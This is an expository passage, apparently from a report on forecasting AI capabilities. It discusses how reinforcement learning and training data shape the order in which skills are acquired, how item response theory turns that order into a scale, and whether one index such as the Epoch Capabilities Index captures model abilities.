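In pretraining, developers influence a model's skills indirectly, through the text it trains on. Reinforcement learning gives them much more direct control, because they pick the tasks and reward success on them. It is easiest to use when a computer can check the answer, so developers can improve mathematics and programming sooner than skills that need a human judge.

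The model's earlier training still limits what reinforcement learning can do, since a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) defines a task's difficulty by how rarely the model reasons correctly about it before post-training. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If the developer teaches the steps one at a time, the model needs about ten attempts to first succeed at each stage, or about 50 in total.

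The paper proves that such a staged curriculum helps if and only if the combined difficulty of the stages is at most a constant multiple of the final task's difficulty. A forecaster who saw no successes in 10,000 attempts might therefore think a capability was years away, when a developer who knew the right intermediate tasks could reach it fairly quickly.

When a model acquires a skill can also depend on when post-training begins. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained a small model to multiply five-digit numbers, using some examples that showed the working and others that gave only the answer. Switching to reinforcement learning partway through worked better than continuing to predict the next token, both for this model and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. A forecast based only on pretraining checkpoints would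 probably predict that skills like these appear later than they do.

Starting with easy material isn't always best at this stage. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compared orderings of mathematics examples for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy worked better depended on the model and the difficulty of the task.

### Learning itself or shared text

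The models in these comparisons were mostly trained on similar text, largely English and largely from the web. If models first acquire the skills that appear most often in that text, they would acquire skills in a similar order even if nothing about learning itself favoured that order. The order would reflect what people write online, and it could change when developers used other data.

The three explanations fit together if skills differ in how many examples they need. If a skill needs τ examples and occurs in a fraction f of documents, a model needs τ/f documents to learn it. Developers set f when they choose the training text. Simplicity and prerequisites affect τ, because a model needs more examples when the solution is complicated or when the model hasn't learned something the skill depends on.

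Two skills are then more likely to keep their order when one takes many more documents to learn than the other. If skill B takes 50 times as many documents as skill A, B comes first only if its text becomes more than 50 times as common relative to A's. If B takes only 10 percent more, a small change in the mixture is enough to reverse the order. Among the simple tasks that Liu and colleagues studied, acquisition times ranged at least twentyfold, from the earliest checkpoints to beyond a trillion tokens. The relative amounts of text for most of these tasks probably vary much less than that across ordinary web mixtures. This would explain why the models learn broad groups of skills in the same order but often differ in the order of neighbouring skills.

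A twentyfold difference could come from either τ or f, so the source of the large gaps remains unclear. The clearest evidence that learning itself contributes comes from the artificial languages, which contained no web text. The first head still formed before copying, but it did not form at all when looking back at earlier tokens didn't help with prediction. For skills without a known dependency, such as translating words and naming capitals, the order may well come mostly from the training text. A model trained mainly on bilingual documents would probably learn to translate earlier.

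Reinforcement learning makes the shared-text explanation less useful for forecasting, because developers can make a task thousands of times as common in training as it is on the web. That is more than enough to reverse most of the gaps seen in pretraining, except where one skill cannot work without another.

Researchers could separate the two influences by training the same network on two sets of text, where the skills that appear most often in one appear least often in the other. If the network acquired the skills in the same order both times, that order would come from learning itself and should carry over to models trained on new kinds of data. If the order reversed, a forecaster would need to know the next model's planned training data, which companies seldom publish in detail.

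## From an order to a measuring scale

The third premise of the forecasting argument is that researchers can turn the order of skills into positions on a scale. They usually try to do this with item response theory (IRT), treating language models as the test-takers. A task can be a single question or a whole skill. For a whole skill, the chance of success is the share of its questions that a model is expected to get right.

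### Distances from a record of passes and failures

On a Guttman scale, passing a task means passing every easier one, so a model's total score is enough to work out which tasks it passed. Koopman and Braeken (2024), in *Investigating the Ordering Structure of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory*, point out that such a scale allows no mistakes, so it is almost impossible to build in practice. It also doesn't measure how much harder one task is than another. The passes and failures would look the same whether multiplication was slightly harder than translation or vastly harder.

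The Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model, replaces certainty with probability. If a test-taker has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit higher and 88 percent when it is two units higher. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so researchers can set the scale's zero point anywhere.

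The distances come from the exceptions to the order. Suppose that a model tries an easy task A and a harder task B, and passes only one of them. The Rasch model implies that

P(passes only A) / P(passes only B) = exp(b_B − b_A)

The model's ability has cancelled out, so researchers can pool models of every strength. If 100 models pass exactly one of the two tasks, and 80 of them pass A, the tasks are about ln(80/20) = 1.4 units apart. If 98 pass A, the gap is about 3.9 units. If all 100 pass A, the estimated gap is infinite, because the data show that the tasks are far apart but not how far. Researchers therefore need a few models that pass the harder task and fail the easier one to measure the distance directly.

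The Rasch model would also remove much of the trouble with pass marks. To succeed at a rate c, a model needs an ability of

θ_c = b + ln(c / (1 − c))

For every task, the last term is 0 at a pass mark of 50 percent and about 1.4 at 80 percent. Raising the pass mark increases the ability needed for every skill by the same amount and doesn't change the order.

In the Rasch model, if one task is harder than another for any test-taker, it is harder for all of them. Psychologists call this invariant item ordering. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (Madison, Wind and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the reasons that some large testing programmes keep the Rasch model even though more flexible models fit better. Another is that a test-taker's total score is enough to estimate their ability, whichever questions they got right.

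### How two tasks change places

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The Rasch model is the special case in which every task has the same discrimination, but skills could easily differ in this respect. For example, success at copying should rise steeply, whereas knowledge of capital cities should rise gently because a model can learn them one at a time.

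The ability needed for a success rate of c is now b + ln(c/(1 − c))/a, so changing the pass mark c no longer shifts the required ability by the same amount on every task. Suppose task A has a difficulty (b) of 0 and a discrimination (a) of 0.5, while task B has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2.

| Pass mark | Ability needed for A | Ability needed for B | Acquired first |
|---|---|---|---|
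| 20% | −2.8 | 0.3 | A |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | A |
| 66% | 1.3 | 1.3 | Tie |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.7 | B |
| 95% | 5.9 | 2.5 | B |

Every model that improves steadily acquires A first if the pass mark is 50 percent, but B first if it is 80 percent. Two research teams using these pass marks could each find a perfectly stable order across hundreds of models, yet their orders would contradict each other.

Which task is harder also depends on the model's ability. A model with an ability of 0.5 succeeds at A 56 percent of the time and at B 27 percent. A model with an ability of 2 succeeds at A 73 percent of the time and at B 88 percent.

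The curves for any two tasks with different discriminations cross at

θ = (a_A b_A − a_B b_B) / (a_A − a_B)

The curves of any two tasks cross unless the tasks have the same discrimination, so the order of difficulty is the same for every possible test-taker only if all tasks share one discrimination. A crossing doesn't matter if it falls outside the range of abilities and pass marks the forecaster cares about. For example, if B had a difficulty of 6 instead of 1, the curves would cross only where both success rates were about 98 percent.

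The relevant pass mark depends on how someone would use the model. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts without being caught has an even chance of at least one success when each attempt works only 7 percent of the time. That success rate requires an ability of −5.3 for A and −0.3 for B, so this attacker could use A long before B. An attacker who gets one chance and wants to be 80 percent sure of success could use B first.

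### Whether real tests keep one order

Even in tests of people, whole sets of questions rarely have an invariant item ordering, Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021) write in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*. They add that ranking questions by their difficulty values is a mistake when the curves cross. In their example, 759 patients answered a questionnaire about climbing stairs. Holding on to the banister was more common than four other difficulties at every level of disability, but the rank of climbing "in a different way" depended on how disabled the patient was. When Madison and colleagues let discrimination vary between questions in their model of a mathematics test for 873 schoolchildren, one question was harder than another for pupils who hadn't mastered the material and easier for those who had.

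In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the Rasch and two-parameter models to the answers of about 100 language models on a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on MMLU questions in seven. Here too, the two-parameter model fitted better in most of the 53 sets of answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, within MMLU, average discrimination is highest in school-level politics and psychology and lowest in three mathematics subjects.

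Low discrimination also makes a task's difficulty hard to estimate. If a curve is nearly flat, the point where it reaches 50 percent may lie far from the ability of any model that researchers have tested. Suppose researchers estimate that the log-odds of success are −0.3 at an ability of 0 and rise by 0.1 per unit of ability, which puts the difficulty at 3. If the true slope is 0.05, the difficulty is 6, although the two curves are almost the same for the tested models.

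Dhar and colleagues also found that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends a lot on its language. When they ranked the same problems by difficulty in different languages, the average correlation between two languages was only 0.50. By the conversion used earlier, about one in three pairs of problems changes order in translation. The correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language, so random error probably explains little of the difference between languages. The discriminations were barely correlated across languages (about 0.10 on average). A forecaster who measures a task's difficulty in one form therefore can't assume that it will be equally difficult in another.

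Koopman and Braeken offer a less demanding standard, which requires groups of tasks to keep their order of difficulty at every level of ability but lets tasks within a group change places. The weaker version requires only the group averages to keep their order, while the stronger one requires every task in the harder group to be harder than every task in the easier group. To test this for, say, word forms and arithmetic, researchers would sort models into bands by their scores on all the other groups and check that arithmetic is harder in every band. Language models seem to acquire broad groups of skills in a stable order and neighbouring skills in an unstable one, so a scale of groups is more likely to hold than a scale of single skills.

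### A scaling law for ability

Researchers can use a scale for forecasting once they know how ability grows. Truong, Tu and colleagues set out to measure this growth in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. They used 37,682 multiple-choice questions from 10 benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. Fitting a separate curve for every checkpoint and question would mean estimating about 249 million numbers, whereas estimating one ability per checkpoint, plus a difficulty and a discrimination per question, takes about 82,000.

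They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

θ = k · log(compute) + m

The constants k and m differ between data mixtures. Under the Rasch model, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Suppose a tenfold increase adds one unit of ability, and a task's difficulty is two units above the present model's ability, so the model succeeds 12 percent of the time. A developer would need 100 times the present compute to reach 50 percent and about 2,400 times to reach 80 percent.

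Truong and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulties from models trained on five of the data mixtures, then used only 50 questions per benchmark to measure the abilities of models trained on the other 20. Their preferred method uses the probability that the model gives to the correct option, rather than marking answers right or wrong. The main test was to predict, from smaller models only, which of two data mixtures would give the higher score at a billion parameters. The method did as well as the best traditional scaling law on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, and better on four other benchmarks.

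The most interesting result for forecasting dangerous capabilities is that, for the models tested, progress on easy questions was a good guide to progress on harder ones of the same kind. The researchers split each benchmark into an easy part and a hard part, and estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy part alone. Predictions based on these estimates closely followed the models' real performance on the hard questions as compute grew. Ability measured on ARC Easy also predicted performance on the harder ARC Challenge, which covers the same school science.

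But the researchers already knew how difficult the hard questions were, because they had calibrated them on answers from models in the five training mixtures, some as large as the models whose results they then predicted. This shows that a new model's ability, measured on easy questions, can predict its results on hard ones, but it doesn't show that a task's difficulty can be inferred from easier tasks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that needing earlier answers is a limitation, and that difficulties measured under one test set-up may not hold under another.

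The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too alike. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, and discrimination varied much less too. The questions on BoolQ and HellaSwag also did little to distinguish between models. A forecaster who wanted a scale for cyber skills would therefore need tasks that span a wide range of difficulty and that each clearly separate weaker models from stronger ones.

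The straight line depends partly on the unit of ability. Researchers could stretch the upper part of the scale and reshape the success curves to match, which would bend the line without changing any predicted probability. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) fits the two-parameter model to 2,211 language models on six benchmarks. It proves that solutions with the same predictions put the models in the same order, which is a weaker guarantee than fixed distances between them. The choice of unit does no harm within the range of models already tested, but two forecasters who extend a straight line beyond that range on different versions of the scale will predict different dates.

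### Lucky guesses and shared habits

Neither formula allows for guessing. A model with very low ability should fail everything, yet it will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. The three-parameter model adds a floor, g:

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sets g to 0.25 for four-option questions and 0 for open questions. Others estimate g for each question, and *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) treats an unusually high value as a sign that the answer may have been in the training data.

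Questions with different floors can change order even when their discriminations are equal. For example, an open question might have a difficulty of 0 and a true-or-false question a difficulty of 1, both with a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of −2 gets the open question right 12 percent of the time and the true-or-false one 52 percent. For a model with an ability of 3, the open question is slightly easier.

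A more serious assumption is local independence, which means that once a model's ability is known, its result on one task should not help predict its result on another. Near-duplicate questions violate this assumption because a model that gets one right will probably get the other right too. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a less obvious violation, in which some models share a trait that the scale doesn't measure, such as skill at following a required answer format. Their results then rise and fall together on every question that depends on that trait.

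*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a trait of this kind in the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from the BBH benchmark. Two versions of the same Mistral model differed by only 17 correct answers overall. On one task, which asks for the funniest misspelling of a name, one version led by about 30 percentage points when the right option was A, and the other led by about 35 points when it was C. Neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model can describe this, because both predict that language models of equal ability do equally well on every group of questions.

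The Mistral pair is a hand-picked example, but answer habits also affected comparisons between models. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's preference for certain answers raised or lowered its score. Removing this effect moved two models whose totals differed by 14 hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. In a separate experiment with 18 models, questions with the same correct answer clustered together less when the researchers scored the full text of the options instead of their letters. Some of the problem therefore comes from the test format, and researchers can reduce it.

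Equally accurate models can disagree without violating the Rasch model. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16 to 66 percent of questions. If two models each had an independent 70 percent chance of answering every question correctly, the Rasch model would predict that they disagree on 42 percent of them. Disagreements violate it only if they follow a pattern, such as the one with option letters.

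Researchers can look for such patterns by subtracting each question's expected result from its actual one and correlating the differences between questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this for several benchmarks and found average correlations close to zero. On ARC and HellaSwag, only about 1 percent of question pairs had correlations above 0.20. This is good evidence against widespread duplication but weaker evidence against shared habits, because a preference for option A creates positive correlations among some questions and negative ones between others, which can cancel out in the average.

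Small correlations also add up. If every pair among 100 equally hard questions has a leftover correlation of 0.05, a score on them is about as precise as a score on 17 independent questions. A researcher who assumed independence would report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be. Assuming independence can also make an order look better than it is. *Violations of local stochastic independence exaggerate scalability in Mokken scaling analysis* describes a health questionnaire whose questions appeared to form a stronger scale than they did because they depended on each other.

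### A small population of close relatives

Psychologists usually calibrate a test on a large sample of people who didn't learn from one another. Language models are fewer and much more closely related. Many are modified copies of the same base model, and most have learned from similar text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33 percent. On the second, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

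Some of this agreement is harmless for IRT, because a well-written wrong option tempts many test-takers and IRT uses only whether each answer is right. But the results suggest that 349 models provide much less independent evidence than 349 people would. If most of the models descend from a few base models, a question that those base models happened to learn early will look easy, even though it may be hard for a new family trained on other data.

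Cai and colleagues deal with this by splitting a model's ability into a part shared by its family and a part that depends on its size and the amount of training text. Their estimates become more reliable with more model families, so adding another 50 versions of the same model can't replace adding a new family. Frontier models come from a handful of companies, so there are few families to use.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that language models are rather alike, and propose using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks to make up for the small number of test-takers. In their simulations of the Rasch model, probabilities from just two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, whereas right-or-wrong answers took at least 64. But the simulated answers followed the Rasch formula almost exactly. Also, although probabilities measure two models' behavior very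 precisely, they can't show whether the same questions would be hard for a third model with a different training history.

Precision is also poor for models far above the questions. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an ability estimate is

1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over all questions)

With 100 questions at a model's level, the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.2. If the questions are four units too easy, the error rises to about 0.75, because the model gets nearly everything right and its few mistakes are mostly chance. *Lost in Benchmarks?* found abilities well above 3 for top models such as DeepSeek-V3, on benchmarks whose hardest questions rarely exceeded 1 in difficulty. The scale is therefore least precise for the newest models, whose position a forecaster most needs to know.

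### Assuming a theory of capability or testing one

Critics can object that IRT assumes what a forecaster wants to find out. The software will produce an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question from any table of right and wrong answers. These numbers have meaning only within a theory of capability, and there are alternatives to IRT. In one, a model either has a skill or lacks it. Jo and Wilson describe another, in which skills form a network and some depend on others. All these theories usually treat mistakes as random, but wording and context affect language models systematically.

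A wrong theory could mislead a forecaster without any obvious sign of failure. Suppose any model that has learned skill X can learn either Y or Z next, depending on its training data, and that half of past models learned Y first and half learned Z first. Under the Rasch model, Y and Z would have the same difficulty, and which one came first would be a matter of chance. A forecaster would therefore give each skill a 50% chance of coming next, although anyone who knew the training data could have predicted which it would be.

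The best reply is that data can contradict IRT's assumptions. If success on a task falls as success on the other tasks rises, the task doesn't belong on the scale. If one task is harder than another for weak models but easier for strong ones, by more than chance would explain, their order is not invariant. Researchers found the letter preferences and the failure on BoolQ by comparing the formulas with real answers.

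The restrictions in the formulas make these tests possible. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) gives the example of a test with one mathematics question and one reading question. If the chance of success can rise and fall freely along the scale, each of the four possible results can be given its own section of the scale. The model then fits perfectly, but a higher position no longer means greater ability in anything. Requiring the chance of success to rise with ability rules this out.

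Researchers don't have to assume an exact S-shaped curve either. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) checks only whether success on one question tends to rise with success on the others, which can also reveal questions with a wrong answer key. Such checks need every model's answer to every question, but many developers publish only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the individual answers, partly because a one-dimensional scale is valid only if a single ability accounts for most of them.

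For a forecaster, the most useful test is to estimate the task difficulties twice, once from older, weaker models and once from newer, stronger ones. If the Rasch model is right, the two sets should agree apart from a shift of the zero point and random error. Madison and colleagues ran a similar check on the schoolchildren they studied, using one sample of mostly low scorers and one of mostly high scorers, and got very similar estimates. If language models failed this test, a scale built from current models would misplace tasks for future models.

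Passing would make the scale a credible summary of the models tested so far, but it would not settle which theory is right. In the example with X, Y and Z, the scale could pass every test for years if all developers used data that led to Y first, then fail with the first model whose data led to Z instead.

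## Whether one scale fits all capabilities

All models can gain capabilities in the same order only if one underlying ability accounts for most of their results. If there are two such abilities, developers can reach the same overall level by improving them in different proportions, and their models will gain capabilities in different orders.

Suppose that programming and biology are separate abilities, and that success at a task depends on only one of them, following the Rasch formula. Two hypothetical models have the same total ability, but it is split differently between programming and biology. A programming task and a biology task each have a difficulty of 2.

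| Model | Programming ability | Biology ability | Success on programming task | Success on biology task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 27% | 73% |

At a pass mark of 50 percent, model A has acquired only the programming task and model B only the biology task. A single scale would give both models the same ability and both tasks the same difficulty, so it would predict 50 percent for each model on each task.

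But a single scale can also fit very well when there are two separate abilities. If every developer improves programming and biology in step, models have abilities of 1 and 1, then 2 and 2, then 3 and 3, and one number describes each model perfectly. A forecaster would discover that the abilities are separate only when a developer improved one without the other. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on developers' choices as well as on how models learn.

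### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The method treats each benchmark as one large task and fits the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the benchmark's average score in place of the chance of answering one question correctly. The fit gives each language model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (its discrimination). Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An old model and a new one with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that took some of the same tests as each of them.

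Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on its scale and GPT-5 at 150. Even on this one scale, which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on how capable the model is. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 percent and 72 percent. To reach 80 percent, a model must be at about 163 for WeirdML but only 152 for ARC-AGI.

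The single number predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81. Ho and colleagues also checked the index against time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 percent of the models, then predicted the rest with an R² of 0.85. When individual benchmarks were used instead of the index, the median R² was 0.62.

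This is good evidence that the index is more informative than a typical benchmark, but weaker evidence for a single ability. Ho and colleagues randomly chose which models to predict, so most fell between older and newer models, and almost any measure that rises with time would have done reasonably well.

Some of the errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have different priorities, and accept that one number cannot fully describe a model.

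### Agreement that comes from release dates

If a single ability accounted for all the results, every benchmark would rank models in the same order, apart from random error. Epoch AI compared the rankings from a set of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. By the conversion used earlier, two benchmarks with that correlation rank a pair of models in the same order roughly 77 percent of the time.

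The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its analysis reverse these figures, but its main text and conclusion fit this version.) The difference is surprisingly small. Two benchmarks agree on which model is better in about 80 percent of pairs of models if they are in the same category, and in about 75 percent if they are not.

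Epoch AI warns that release dates can inflate these correlations. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Suppose that, among models released at the same time, two abilities are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but that both rise by 2 a year. Their correlation will be 0.75 among models spread evenly over three years, but only about 0.08 among models spread evenly over six months.

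Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models and five benchmarks, this sum, called the first component, captured 90 percent of the variation. He then subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date and repeated the analysis. The first component still captured 77 percent of the remaining variation, and models that scored higher than their release date predicted on one benchmark tended to do so on the other four.

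So the common dimension does not come only from the passage of time, at least on these five benchmarks. But it may have weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the first component captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models released up to March 2024, but 64 percent among four models released after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to show a real change, since even unrelated scores could easily produce a first component of about that size.

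### Separating size from ability

Model size, like release date, could create a common dimension, because larger models do better on most tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from the BBH benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and working out dates. The average rank correlation between two kinds of task was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains part of the agreement, but models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well on others.

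Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects a model's abilities and the abilities affect its scores. Each ability follows

ability = w · log(number of parameters) + remainder

with its own value of w. A standard factor analysis of the same scores, which leaves out size, had found one dominant factor with 72 percent of the variation that the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors had 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

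Kearns's own results suggest instead that the dominant factor split because the structured model also replaced the straight lines of the standard analysis with S-shaped curves. When he used the curves but left out size, the three factors' shares were 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as before. The structured model predicted scores on left-out tasks slightly better than an approach based on principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

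A forecaster may not want to remove the effect of size anyway, because if the next model is larger, the abilities that grow with size will move it up the scale. It matters more whether every ability responds to a developer's choices in the same way. Cai and colleagues, who fitted four abilities, found that mathematics depended more on the amount of training text and common-sense reasoning more on model size. Two developers with the same computing budget could therefore produce models with different strengths if one trained a small model for longer and the other trained a larger model on less text.

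### One factor, three or eight

Researchers have not agreed on how many dimensions are needed to describe models' capabilities. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. He also reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in 591 models, plus a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight dimensions, including instruction following, understanding of long documents and graduate-level reasoning.

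The studies disagree partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors. The study that found one factor used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors that appear in random data of the same shape. The study that found eight factors kept those that each explained more variation than an average single test, and aimed to cover 85 percent of the variation together. The second approach can keep small factors that the first would treat as noise.

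The ADeLe Team, which develops its own scales for AI capabilities, points out that the results also depend on which models and tests are chosen. Factor analysis cannot find a capability that every model has, or that none has, because it creates no differences between models. A separate ability to plan long cyberattacks could therefore be missing from all of these studies until some models acquired it. Even if today's models differ along a single dimension, the next dangerous capability may not lie on it.

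The ADeLe Team avoids this problem by defining its dimensions in advance. It uses 18 capabilities, such as attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question requires. For 15 models, on kinds of task that were new to the prediction method, the method distinguished a question the model would get right from one it would get wrong 73 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The dimensions stay the same when new models arrive, but they give no single order, so a forecaster would need to predict the next model's level on all 18.

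### Claudiness

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in the data behind the ECI. The first dimension captured about half the variation, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, but badly at understanding images and at the hardest mathematics problems.

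The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all versions of Claude, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI. The statistical evidence is weak, and Burnham had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could have strengthened or hidden a small component. But the pattern is consistent with the errors Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, in largely the same data, and with Anthropic's well-known focus on programming.

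Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and they rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for the work on each one. He regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a company that concentrated on programming did not also get exceptional mathematics.

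The difference matters a lot for dangerous capabilities. In a deep world, a model would get better at cyberattacks and biology as it improved generally, and the index could show roughly when those capabilities would arrive. In a contingent world, a dangerous capability would arrive when a developer worked on it or on something closely related, so a forecaster would learn more from developers' plans than from the index. Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not trained on, to see whether the scores still follow general capability, but he says this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

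### Four abilities and human test-takers

A single scale of difficulty fails most clearly when it has to cover both people and models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern.

In September 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. In their version, a benchmark's expected score is

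g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

where each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each λ is the weight that the benchmark gives to that ability, d is its difficulty and g is the score expected from guessing. They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each one:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from science and mathematics benchmarks, including tests of hazardous knowledge;
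- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software projects;
- legacy question answering, from older benchmarks that many models have nearly solved.

The best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, but on fluid intelligence they were probably ahead of only the average adult. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did. Some of that improvement may come from including people, whose results a single scale was bound to fit badly, so it doesn't show that models differ from one another in four important ways.

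The data were also too thin to determine the four abilities without further assumptions. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs split between two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and assumed that each new release in a model family would usually improve on the last. All ten runs then found the same four abilities, although four of the runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic capabilities.

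Legacy question answering may reflect the age of the tests more than a distinct ability. The benchmarks that define it most clearly had no results for models released after mid-2024, so they cannot show whether newer models differ on it.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which is doubtful for many dangerous tasks. Suppose an attack requires both finding a flaw and planning how to use it, and a model succeeds at the first 90 percent of the time and at the second 10 percent. If the two are independent, the model completes the attack 9 percent of the time. A formula that adds the two abilities could predict 50 percent, because the strength and the weakness cancel out. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but its estimates did not stabilize.

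### The objection about units

Even if a single scale fit every model, ten points might not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on it. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the distances on the ECI come from the curve the researchers chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 27 to 50 percent as one unit of capability and a rise from 50 to 88 percent as two. A different curve would give different distances and could fit the data almost equally well. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, R² went from 0.864 to 0.868.

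Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This may be impossible to check. In the original version of the index, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier improvement more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse data on the older models may explain this. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the distances were never meaningful enough to compare.

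Time horizons can have the same problem, even though minutes are real units, because they measure task length and capability need not be proportional to task length. Lewis points out that the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains on the index would appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

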